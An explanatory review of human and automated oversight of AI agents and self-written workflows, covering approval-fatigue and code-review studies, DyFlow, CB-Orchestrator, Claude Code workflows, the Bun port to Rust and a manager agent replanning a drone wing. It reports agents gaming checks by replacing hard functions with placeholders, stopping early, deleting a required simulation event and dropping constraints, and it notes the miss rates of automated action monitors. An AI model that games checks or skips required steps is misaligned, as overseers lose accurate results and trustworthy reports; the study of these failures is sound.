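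To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a language model to review each action blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed.

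The decline over a session is good evidence of fatigue, but the 13.6% may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours. Willison accepted that constant approval requests make people careless, but he wanted more independent confirmation that the automated check works, especially against malicious instructions in material an agent reads. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's account of building the check, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

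Data from real use support the same conclusion as the experiment, though more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Whether review catches errors

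People examine plans more closely than single commands, but their scrutiny doesn't always improve the plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) divided 248 people among four versions of a simulated assistant. Depending on the version, participants could edit the assistant's plan before it started, review each action as it ran, do both, or do neither. They worked on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Three of the assistant's plans were good and three had faults.

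Editing improved one of the faulty plans from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale. It made another faulty plan worse and lowered the scores of all three good plans from 5.0 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. The plan that improved put two currency exchanges into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. Without editing, this plan never produced a correct result. Even so, between 80% and 89% of the participants who could not edit it said they trusted it, about the same as for the good plans.

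Reviewing actions helped most where the fault appeared during execution. For a trip to Japan, the plan was good but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and reviewing its actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, though, neither kind of involvement significantly changed that share. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. A better planner would leave people with fewer faults to fix, but their edits could still damage a good plan.

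People who review an agent's finished work can miss defects and still be confident in the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a requirement. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which results were available (39%). For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

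In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so laziness does not explain most of the misses. The problem was that much of this checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, but overlooked what it meant in five of them.

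Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people thought they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the success rate rose from 28% to 51%. This could partly reflect practice, and the defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The 39% success rate is therefore not a general estimate of how well programmers review code.

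*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people more of an agent's process helps them oversee it. The paper reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants could read a full record of the agent's steps and take over the browser. Even so, when the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

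For the last study, the researchers built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. These effect sizes are rough because the study had so few participants. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a sensible-looking workflow can make a bad result easier to accept.

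Human review is still useful. Participants in the programming study readily noticed code that visibly failed, and a reviewer with enough time and the right test could find the silent defects too. But review takes time and effort, and an agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

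### What it means to run without oversight

A system runs without oversight when no person is in a position to see what it is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, and correct or stop it before the consequences become hard to reverse. This doesn't depend on who planned the steps. A system without approval points can still be overseen if someone is watching closely enough to intervene.

To oversee a workflow, a person needs enough information, knowledge and time to notice a serious mistake. Approving steps out of habit therefore isn't oversight, and neither is keeping a log that nobody is expected to read. An automated check isn't oversight either, however well it performs, because only a person can have oversight. Replacing a tired approver with a good automated check can make a system safer without giving anyone more oversight of it.

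A person can also oversee one kind of decision but not another, like the engineer who sees every action but never the plan. How quickly the person has to act depends on the work. A customs officer who audits a declaration a week later can still collect the missing duty, but a week is too long if an agent has reopened an unsafe bridge to lorries.

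## Fixed, adaptive and self-written workflows

Developers call a workflow "dynamic" if it retries a failed job, if a program tuned it overnight, or if an agent rewrites it halfway through a run. These workflows differ in how much can change and when. Both differences matter for control, because a workflow can change a lot during design and still be fixed once it runs.

### Five degrees of change

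Shin and colleagues distinguish five levels of transition rule, which are easiest to compare on a single task. Suppose an engineer wants to know the highest stress in a bridge deck when a 40-tonne lorry crosses it. A simulation divides the deck into a mesh of small elements, solves the equations of motion in short time steps and reports the peak stress. A finer mesh gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Sometimes the solver diverges, meaning its numbers grow without limit and the result is useless.

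The lowest level is static:

δ: S × Σ → S

As in the state machine for the bridge report, the current stage and the input determine the next stage. The simulation goes from meshing to solving to reporting. If the solver diverges, the run stops because the transition function δ has no entry for divergence.

An adaptive workflow also takes account of observations, O:

δ: S × Σ × O → S

Here O could be the solver's own estimate of its error. If the estimate starts to grow, δ sends the work back to the solving stage with a shorter time step. In mathematical terms this is a small change, because anyone could treat each pair of input and observation as a single input and get a static rule with a longer table. The engineer still has to write every branch in advance. Shin and colleagues describe the resulting explosion of if-then-else conditions as the reason for moving to the next level, learning:

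δₜ₊₁ = L(δₜ, H)

The learning function L takes the current rule δₜ and the history H of earlier results, and returns a new version of the rule. After simulating fifty bridges, the system might start every arch bridge with a short time step because simulations with longer steps kept diverging, even though nobody wrote that rule. The formula doesn't specify how much time passes between t and t + 1. If L updates the rule only between simulations, each simulation still follows a fixed rule.

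At the optimizing level, the system looks for the best rule instead of waiting for experience to improve it:

δ* = arg min J(δ)

The cost function J assigns a cost to every possible rule, and δ* is the rule with the lowest cost. Suppose J is the computing time in hours plus twice the error in per cent. Refining the mesh once takes 4 hours and leaves an error of 5%, for a cost of 14. Refining it until the stress settles takes 9 hours and leaves an error of 1%, for a cost of 11, so the system chooses that rule. If the engineer had counted each per cent of error as one hour instead of two, the costs would be 9 and 10, and the system would choose the quicker rule. Whoever writes J therefore still has a good deal of influence over the rule, even though no person writes the rule itself.

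The fifth level, intelligent, changes the whole machine:

M′ = Ω(M, C, G)

The operator Ω takes the existing machine M, the context C and the goals G, and returns a new machine M′, which may have different stages, transitions and goals. If the simulated deck bends less than the sensors on the real bridge indicate, the system might add a stage that models the soil under the piers. It might even drop the question about peak stress and investigate whether a pier is sinking.

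Dynamic planning belongs at this level but needs only part of what Ω allows. An engineer may welcome the soil model and still want the question to stay the same. Shin and colleagues also place all agents based on language models here, which is too high for some of them, since an agent that picks from five tools inside a developer-written loop may never add a stage or change a goal. A system also doesn't have to climb the levels in order, since an agent can replan one simulation without having learned anything from the previous fifty.

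### Why a changeable rule is harder to check

Shin and colleagues write that verification goes from tractable for a static δ to undecidable for Ω. They assert this in one sentence, so we need to work out what it can cover.

The state machine for the bridge report has six stages and six inputs, so δ has at most 36 entries. A program can follow every path from the start and establish whether any of them reaches "done" without passing through "awaiting approval". For a large parallel job this could take impractically long, but the procedure always ends with an answer. (The answer concerns only the path. It provides no assurance that a language model will draft a correct chapter at any stage along it.)

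Adding observations makes the table longer, but learning changes the rule itself. The engineer then has to repeat the check after every update or prove that L cannot produce a bad rule from any history. With optimization, the engineer also has to examine the cost function J, because one that counted only hours would favour a rule that skips the error check.

A question is undecidable if no single procedure can give the right answer in every case. In the standard example, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The same reasoning applies to Ω if it may be any program and may keep adding stages. For any program P, one could build an Ω that runs P and, if P finishes, publishes the bridge report without approval. A procedure that could predict unapproved publication for every Ω could therefore also determine, for every P, whether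 it finishes, which is impossible.

This rules out a universal test for planners, but engineers can still check a lot. If the publishing tool is behind a lock that the agent cannot change, no plan can publish the report without approval. Limiting the number of steps and stages makes the question decidable again, although there may be too many cases to check. A person or program can also examine each new machine M′ before it runs, which is often easier than proving something about the Ω that produced it.

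### When the plan is made

Research on automatic workflow design has used "dynamic" in at least three senses, which differ in when the system makes its plan.

The oldest of the three is search before deployment. ADAS and AFlow, both from 2024, try out many workflow designs on example problems and keep the best. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that runs more of its trials on variations of designs that have already scored well. Each search produces one workflow for a whole type of task. The search is at Shin and colleagues' optimizing level, but users get a fixed workflow written by a program. Searching doesn't always improve results. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DyFlow*, and Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *CB-Orchestrator*, both tested ADAS against a single plain prompt to the same model, and ADAS had the lower average score both times.

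ScoreFlow and MaAS, from early 2025, fit the workflow to each query. ScoreFlow trains a model to write the workflow. MaAS learns a probability distribution over agent designs and configures one for each query, so an easy sum might get one model call and a hard proof might get a group of agents. Both finish the workflow before executing it. MaAS also resembles methods that search for a workflow in advance, because it learns its distribution beforehand. Wang and colleagues emphasise that MaAS configures agents for the query, while Sun and colleagues discuss it among methods that search for a good architecture.

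The third sense is the only one in which the system revises its plan during execution. DyFlow is an example.

### DyFlow's loop

DyFlow has two main parts, a planner (which Wang and colleagues call the designer) and an executor. They take turns:

1. A small model condenses the state of the run into a summary. The state includes the task, earlier plans, results and errors.
2. The planner reads the summary and draws a task graph for the next stage only. Each node combines one of eleven templates, such as "generate an answer" or "review a solution", with a specific instruction and a list of the earlier results it needs.
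3. The executor runs the nodes in order and saves each result in a shared memory.
4. The program updates the state and returns to the first step. The loop ends when the planner chooses the "terminate" template, when an error makes it impossible to continue, or when the run reaches its limit on stages.

Wang and colleagues write the planning step as Gₜ ~ π(· | f(sₜ)), where sₜ is the state at stage t, f condenses it, and π gives the probability of each possible graph Gₜ. The graphs contain no branches or loops. If a review finds a mistake, the planner can put a correction and another review into the next graph, which has the effect of a loop. In state-machine terms, the planner writes δ one piece at a time and receives the results of each piece before writing the next, but it cannot add new templates to the existing eleven.

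One published example is a geometry problem about a triangle with AB = 10, AC = b, b > 10 and sin B = 3/5. The task is to find the difference between the two possible lengths of BC. Since cos B can be 4/5 or −4/5, the lengths are √(b² − 36) + 8 and √(b² − 36) − 8, and the difference is 16. Given a simple instruction to reason step by step, the model considered only the positive cosine and answered 6. DyFlow's first stage identified both cases. The second calculated a length for each and reviewed them, the third refined the answer and reviewed it again, and the fourth wrote it up correctly. The example shows the benefit of splitting the problem more clearly than the benefit of replanning, because the published account doesn't specify what the third stage corrected.

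For their main tests, Wang and colleagues used Phi-4, a fairly small open model, as the executor. They trained a copy of it as the planner, first on about 1,500 successful stage plans from runs with the larger GPT-4.1, then on about 2,000 plans labelled by whether the run had succeeded. The training problems came from the medical, mathematical and logical benchmarks, but not from the social and coding ones. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

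| Method | Social | Medical | Maths | Logic | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.5 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 40.0 | 86.6 | 53.4 |
| AFlow | 11.5 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 89.0 | 57.5 |
| MaAS | 13.4 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 44.0 | 88.4 | 57.7 |
| DyFlow, planning only once | 11.5 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 40.0 | 89.6 | 56.5 |
| DyFlow | 17.2 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 48.7 | 92.1 | 61.4 |

DyFlow came first on all five benchmarks, but the test sets were small, and it solved between five and ten more problems on each than the next-best automated method. The last two rows give the most direct comparison for replanning. When the planner had to lay out the whole solution in one stage, without feedback, the average fell by five points, to below AFlow and MaAS. Some of that drop may have occurred because Wang and colleagues had trained this planner to work in stages and then tested it on planning everything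 at once. Replacing the planner's tailored operations with a fixed template lowered the average by almost as much, 4.5 points.

The benefit also depended on the executor. With GPT-4o-mini, DyFlow raised the maths score only from 64.8% to 65.2% and left the logic score unchanged. With the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, it raised the social reasoning score from 21.0% to 42.8%. All of these models are now old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern suggests that a good plan helps little if the model can't carry out its steps.

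Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that DyFlow is never worse than a static workflow. The argument is that a planner is free to ignore all feedback and issue the same plan every time, so the best possible planner must do at least as well as the best fixed plan. That is correct, but it concerns the best possible planner and not the one they trained. Their second result is more informative about real planners. If the choice at stage k costs at most εₖ compared with the best choice, the total loss over T stages is at most

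ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

If a run has ten stages and loses up to 0.02 at each, its score could fall as much as 0.2 below the best achievable. Each additional chance to revise the plan also adds a risk of making it worse.

DyFlow had no access to search engines, databases or other external tools, so the unexpected problems it had to handle were flaws in the model's own reasoning, not server outages or outdated inspection records.

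### Choosing a plan instead of writing one

Some later work has moved towards more replanning, but CB-Orchestrator, published in October 2026, moves towards less, on the grounds that "choosing is much easier than creating".

Before deployment, a language model writes a workflow for each of a set of training problems. If the workflow fails, the model revises it using the error messages and a record of the run, or the system borrows one that solved a similar problem. For the MATH benchmark, this produced a pool of 68 workflows. The system then learns which workflow suits which problem. Sun and colleagues treat this as a contextual bandit, a standard type of learning problem in which a program repeatedly picks one option for the situation at hand and sees only how well that option did. During training, each workflow gets a score

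f(x) + α · u(x)

where x describes the pairing of problem and workflow, f(x) is the predicted success, u(x) is large for pairings unlike those already tried, and α sets how much the system explores. In use, the exploration term disappears and the system runs the workflow with the highest predicted success. In one of the published cases, workflow 31 solved a training problem about decimal expansions on which workflow 3 failed, and for a problem about trigonometric curves it was the reverse. The selector then sent similar test problems to the right one each time.

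Across two maths and two coding benchmarks, CB-Orchestrator averaged 81.4%, compared with 79.8% for MaAS and 78.8% for AFlow. On MATH, it used about 30% fewer training tokens (the pieces of text for which model providers charge) than any other method that reports them, even counting those used to build the pool. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require tools, it scored highest of the methods compared, but only 21%, partly because the model was GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. Sun and colleagues did not test DyFlow, so it is unclear whether a well-chosen plan does better than one that the system revises along the way.

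A pool makes the system easier to check, because an engineer could inspect 68 workflows in advance or fill the pool with workflows that experts have already approved. However, the basic system can't respond if the chosen workflow turns out to be unsuitable halfway through. An optional mode adds workflows for queries that the pool doesn't cover, but it doesn't change a plan that is already running.

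### How Claude Code writes and runs its own script

Claude Code's dynamic workflows brought self-written plans into a commercial product. When a user asks for a workflow, Claude writes a JavaScript script, and a runtime executes it and starts the agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, the script can start one agent, start several at once and wait for all of them, or send every item in a list through the same steps. The script stores the agents' results in its variables, and only the final answer returns to the original conversation.

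Anthropic gives three reasons for moving the plan out of that conversation. On long tasks, Claude sometimes stops early, such as after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It also tends to favour its own results when judging them, and it gradually loses details of the original instructions. A loop in code continues through the remaining items, and a separate agent can review work it didn't write.

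A script for the bridge report might look like this in simplified form:

```
for each bridge, in parallel:
    draft = agent("Draft the entry for this bridge")
    repeat at most 3 times:
        errors = agent("Look for errors in this draft")
        if there are no errors: leave the loop
        draft = agent("Correct these errors in the draft")
    add draft to entries

report = agent("Write a summary of all the entries")
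```

The number of reviews depends on the results. One bridge may need a single review and another three, and neither Claude nor the user knows which in advance. The script itself does not change as it runs. If a reviewer notices that a bridge no longer exists, the script can only send the draft back for correction, because it has no line for requesting drawings of the new bridge. If a draft still has errors after the third round, the script adds it to the report anyway, because Claude overlooked that case when writing the script. In Shin and colleagues' terms, Claude acts as Ω when it writes the script, and the running script is an adaptive workflow.

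Failures can go unnoticed in the same way. If an agent hits an error it can't recover from, the script receives an empty result. Anthropic's sample script removes empty results before it continues. A bridge report built on that pattern could have only 39 entries, with no warning that any were missing.

In an interactive session, Claude Code can show the planned phases before a run and let the user start the run, cancel it, or open the script to read or edit it. This prompt lets the user approve the plan as a whole, but whether it appears depends on the user's permission settings. It never appears in non-interactive runs, where the launch is subject to whatever permission rules or automated checks are in force. During a run, the user can see each agent's instructions, recent tool calls and results, and can stop one agent or all of them.

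A stopped run can resume because the runtime saves each agent's result. The runtime executes the script again from the top, and agents that had finished return their saved results. This works only if the script makes the same requests in the same order, so the runtime blocks access to the clock and to random numbers. If someone has edited the script, the first agent with changed instructions runs again, and so does every agent after it. An early change can therefore mean redoing most of the work. If a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order, changing B's instructions makes B, C and D run again, while changing D's makes only D run again.

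Like ScoreFlow, Claude Code has the model write a workflow for one task and finish it before execution begins. Replanning happens outside the script, when Claude or the user edits and relaunches it, or when Claude reads the results and writes another. With the ultracode setting, Claude decides when a task needs a workflow, and one request can lead to several in a row, for example one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. Such a sequence resembles DyFlow's loop, with a whole script in place of each small graph. A user can also save a script and run it again as a command, which makes it a fixed workflow.

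### The port of Bun

The largest well-documented use of the feature is the port of Bun, a toolkit for running, building and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig often leaves it to the programmer to free memory, and mistakes in doing this had repeatedly caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* presents the port as an example of what the feature can do. It reports that the port produced roughly 750,000 lines of Rust, took eleven days from the first commit to the merge, and passed 99.8% of the existing tests.

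The last figure was interim. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, traces it to a post by Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, about five days before the merge, and it applied to one version of Linux. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that by the merge on 14 May, all the tests passed on every platform and the team had not skipped or deleted any. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product, but the code is public and outsiders have since used it heavily.

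Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. For each of the 1,448 Zig files, one agent wrote a Rust version, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the code worked at first. The next workflows used the compiler's error messages, about 16,000 at one point, as a list of tasks, and later ones did the same with failing tests. The model calls would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Nobody can verify that estimate, but the difference would be large even if it were inaccurate.

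The task was unusually well suited to this method. The old code specified what the new code should do, and the tests, which included more than a million individual checks, were written in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions. Sumner still counted 19 known regressions by July, all since fixed. One came from a check that also updated a list of files. Rust removes checks of that type from release builds, so the update was removed too, and the bug did not appear in debug builds.

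Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed that the copy on his computer contained a version of Bun that had not been officially released. The software company Prisma also put the Rust version into production, after the last Zig version had left database connections hanging whenever a server woke from standby. The stable release took longer than the port. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists missed dates from 7 July onwards and complains of more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision). Bun 1.4 was released on 20 August. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, report up to 35% lower memory use, but they had also changed how Bun allocates memory, so not all of the saving is due to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, lists 166 issues fixed in the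 release of 10 October.

Anthropic's announcement attributes the whole port to dynamic workflows, but Sumner's account gives the person in charge a larger role. Sumner chose Rust, decided to convert everything at once instead of piece by piece, and required a close translation that left improvements for later. Sumner spent three hours with Claude working out a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and the process was tried on three files before the other 1,445 were converted. Sumner also made the decision to merge, after checking that the tests had really run.

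Sumner also did much of the replanning. Two minutes into the full conversion, agents that shared a working copy of the code began to hide and overwrite each other's changes. Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to forbid the commands responsible, then split the work across four copies to speed it up. Later, agents assigned to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and justified this in long comments. Sumner added a rule that reviewers must reject any workaround that needs a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases Claude could change the process once instructed, but it was a person who noticed that the process was producing the wrong thing.

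The division of labour at Bun has probably shifted since. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of the project's pull requests used to come from people prompting Claude and now come from "Claude prompting Claude". The remark covers who starts the work but not who decides which changes to accept.

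## What an agent must be able to do to plan and revise a workflow

During the port of Bun, Claude could rewrite the workflow when told to, but Sumner had to notice that the process was going wrong. These are separate abilities, and an agent that manages a workflow on its own needs both, along with several others. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) calls such an agent a Manager Agent and defines its problem mathematically.

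### The manager's problem as a game

Masters and colleagues model the work as a partially observable stochastic game. It is a game because the manager and the workers all make decisions, possibly with different aims. It is stochastic because the same action can have different results, for example when a worker takes longer than usual. It is partially observable because each participant sees only part of what is going on. At any moment, the work is in a state

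s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩

with five components:

- G is the task graph, including the status and owner of each task.
- W is the set of workers, human or AI, with their skills, current assignments, availability and cost.
- C is the record of messages between participants.
- X is everything the tasks have produced so far, such as documents, code and data.
- U is the set of weights that the client gives to goals such as cost, speed and quality. The weights can change during the run.

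In each round, every participant receives an observation and chooses an action. P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that, when the participants take the combined actions a in state s, the work moves to state s′ and they observe o. The manager receives a reward for meeting the client's goals, weighted by U, and a penalty for breaking constraints. It must always satisfy hard constraints, such as safety limits, but can break soft ones, such as deadlines, and accept the penalty.

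The manager sees the task graph, basic information about the workers, and the messages. It may not see the client's preferences, the contents of the products, or the workers' detailed logs. For example, it can see that a stress simulation has finished, but must open the result to learn the stress. Preferences are harder to find out because they may not be in any file. In the airfoil run, the human manager asked for a more standard camber only after seeing a design without one.

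The manager can take three kinds of action. It can inspect the work, for instance by opening a task's log. It can change the graph by adding, removing or splitting tasks and by changing the connections between them. It can also delegate by assigning tasks and sending messages. Inspecting doesn't move the work forward, but without it the manager has less information for choosing its other actions.

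The model defines the problem but does not solve it. It is useful mainly because it separates the true state of the work from what the manager knows about it. The best strategy for the manager depends on how the workers behave, which changes as people and capable agents learn. In the simulator that Masters and colleagues built on the model, managers based on GPT-5 struggled to meet goals, constraints and deadlines together.

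### Seven abilities

Masters and colleagues list five core capabilities: structuring the workflow, assigning workers, monitoring, adapting the plan and communicating with the client. The table has seven because it splits adapting the plan into noticing a problem and revising the plan, and adds keeping to constraints. An agent may notice a problem and still revise badly, and keeping to constraints can also fail on its own. The table also widens communicating with the client to asking or stopping, since the manager has to know when to end a run.

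| Ability | Takes in | Produces | How a run fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the goal | the goal, and what the workers and tools can do | a task graph | a necessary task is missing, or nobody can do one of the tasks |
| Assigning workers | task requirements, skills, availability, cost | a worker for each task | results are poor, or work piles up behind one worker |
| Monitoring | task status, logs, messages | an up-to-date picture of the run | a stuck task holds up everything that depends on it |
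| Noticing a failed assumption | results, and the assumptions behind the plan | the false assumption and the tasks that rest on it | later tasks build on a wrong result |
| Changing the remaining plan | the false assumption, the old graph, finished results | a new graph for the rest of the work | the run repeats the failed step or throws away good work |
| Keeping to constraints | limits, required checks, the proposed change | acceptance or rejection of the change | the run reaches its goal by skipping a required check |
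| Asking or stopping | open questions, remaining budget, limits of authority | a question, a finished result or an explained halt | the agent guesses, or continues without making progress |

A task graph can look sensible and still be impossible to carry out. In *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026), an agent links the request to a database of known capabilities, and a solver searches for a plan that meets every condition. If no such plan exists, the system proposes an adaptation, and the solver tries again once the user confirms it. This works only if the database is accurate. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) identifies dependence on precise digital descriptions of the equipment as a limitation of such systems.

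A manager assigning workers cannot assume that the best worker for one task is good at a closely related one. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on programs for finite element analysis, the standard way to calculate stresses by dividing a structure into small pieces. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code most often, in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty code. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, with a score of 82.6%.

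Monitoring also uses tokens. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), agents built simulation models of production systems from written requests. Six of 243 attempts ran out of tokens. The software offered no way to wait for a long calculation, and in four of the six, the agent had used up its tokens by repeatedly checking whether one had finished.

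When an assumption fails, an agent must also find where the error began. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models tend to place an error later in their reasoning than its root cause, although dividing the reasoning into discrete steps helps. A manager with the same tendency would repair the task that exposed the problem rather than the one that caused it.

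The manager then has to decide how much of the old plan to keep. The replanning prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) instructs the model to judge whether the plan is salvageable, and either start over or continue from the last successful action. *OceanMind* (2026) describes stricter rules for replanning in an agent system that analyses ocean data. The planner receives the failed step, the error message, the old plan and the completed results. Its new plan must pass the same validation as the original, and it reuses valid results. The system limits the number of revisions and stops with an explicit failure message if no valid repair exists.

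An agent can easily drop a constraint while repairing a workflow. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it when the scanning service is down. The agent could use another scanner or upload the file unscanned, and the file would arrive either way. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a similar problem during the development of a system that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. A model rewrote a whole input file to remove some warnings and deleted the event that drove the calculation, so the simulator exited without taking a time step. The system now allows only local edits to user-supplied input files and checks that the required working parts remain.

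Agents often fail to ask what an ambiguous request means. In one request, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote that demand had doubled, but the model they supplied already included the increase. In all nine attempts, the agent doubled demand again without asking. Taverniers and colleagues' system does refer one conflict to a person before the run: two features that crash the simulator when combined. But its developers knew about that conflict in advance and wrote a rule for it, which is easier than recognising an ambiguity that nobody has listed.

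### Replanning a wing that is too weak

Suppose a client wants a light, efficient wing for a drone. (*Engineering.ai* describes a real agent run of this type, which balanced aerodynamic efficiency, strength and noise.) The manager agent starts with this graph:

```
requirements → airfoil search → geometry → flow simulation → stress simulation → drawings
material data → stress simulation
```

The airfoil search maximizes the lift-to-drag ratio at the lift the drone needs. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design wings, uses the same kind of objective. The search's objective has no term for strength, and thin airfoils usually have less drag, so the search returns an airfoil with a thickness of 9% of the chord. The geometry and flow simulation steps succeed, but the stress simulation then calculates the load in a sharp pull-up and gives a peak stress of 150% of the permitted value.

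The simulation ran without errors, so the graph lists it as finished and the drawings as ready to start. The arrow between them means only that the simulation has to finish, whatever the result. Fortunately, the manager has not yet assigned the drawings to anyone. It now takes these actions:

| Step | Action | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the stress simulation's log | inspect | the peak is at the wing root |
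| 2 | Add a hand calculation of the root stress and give it to another agent | change graph, delegate | about the same stress, so the simulation is probably right |
| 3 | Open the airfoil search | inspect | the search had no minimum thickness |
| 4 | Ask the client to choose between a thicker, heavier wing and a more expensive material | delegate | the client accepts the extra weight |
| 5 | Add a new airfoil search with a minimum thickness of 12%, then new geometry, flow and stress tasks | change graph | four new tasks |
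| 6 | Make the drawings depend on the new stress simulation instead of the old one | change graph | the drawings have to wait |
| 7 | Assign the four new tasks | delegate | the tasks run in order |
| 8 | Open the new stress result | inspect | 88% of the permitted stress |
| 9 | Assign the drawings | delegate | the last task starts |

The 12% figure comes from the hand calculation. In a solid wing with the same chord and load, bending stress falls roughly with the square of the thickness. At 12%, the stress should be about 84% of the permitted value (150% × (9/12)²), while 11% would still be slightly too thin. The thicker wing is also a third heavier. If the old wing made up a tenth of the drone's weight, the drone now needs about 3% more lift, which raises the estimated stress to 87%. The manager also has to pass the new lift on to the airfoil search, or the search will optimise the wing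 for a drone that is too light.

The active part of the graph now looks like this:

```
requirements → airfoil search 2 → geometry 2 → flow simulation 2 → stress simulation 2 → drawings
flow simulation → hand calculation → airfoil search 2
material data → hand calculation
material data → stress simulation 2
```

The graph is acyclic, so each repeated step is a new task. The requirements and material data remain valid, so nobody has to redo them. The old search, geometry and stress simulation stay on record, but the drawings no longer depend on them.

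Several worse repairs would also have produced a complete graph. A manager that blamed the last step might have adjusted the simulation's mesh until the stress fell below the limit, raised the limit even though it is a hard constraint, or deleted the stress simulation. The drawings would still have gone out on time, but the wing might break.

### The arithmetic of recovery

A simple calculation shows how much recovery can matter. The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.98, a run of 50 steps succeeds with probability

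0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the manager detects a failed step with probability d = 0.8 and repairs a detected failure with probability r = 0.9. The success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p)dr = 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.9944

and the whole run succeeds with probability 0.9944⁵⁰ ≈ 0.76.

A manager can also spoil work that was fine. If it ruins a fraction f of the good steps, the success rate per step is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dr. Revision then helps only if

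f < (1 − p)dr / p ≈ 1.5%

The threshold is so low because good steps outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, which gives the manager far more chances to break a good step than to fix a bad one.

| Detection d | Repair r | Good steps spoiled f | Success of a 50-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| no recovery | no recovery | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.49 |

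When the manager misses most errors, as in the last two rows, even perfect repair adds only one percentage point, while raising detection from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 28 points.

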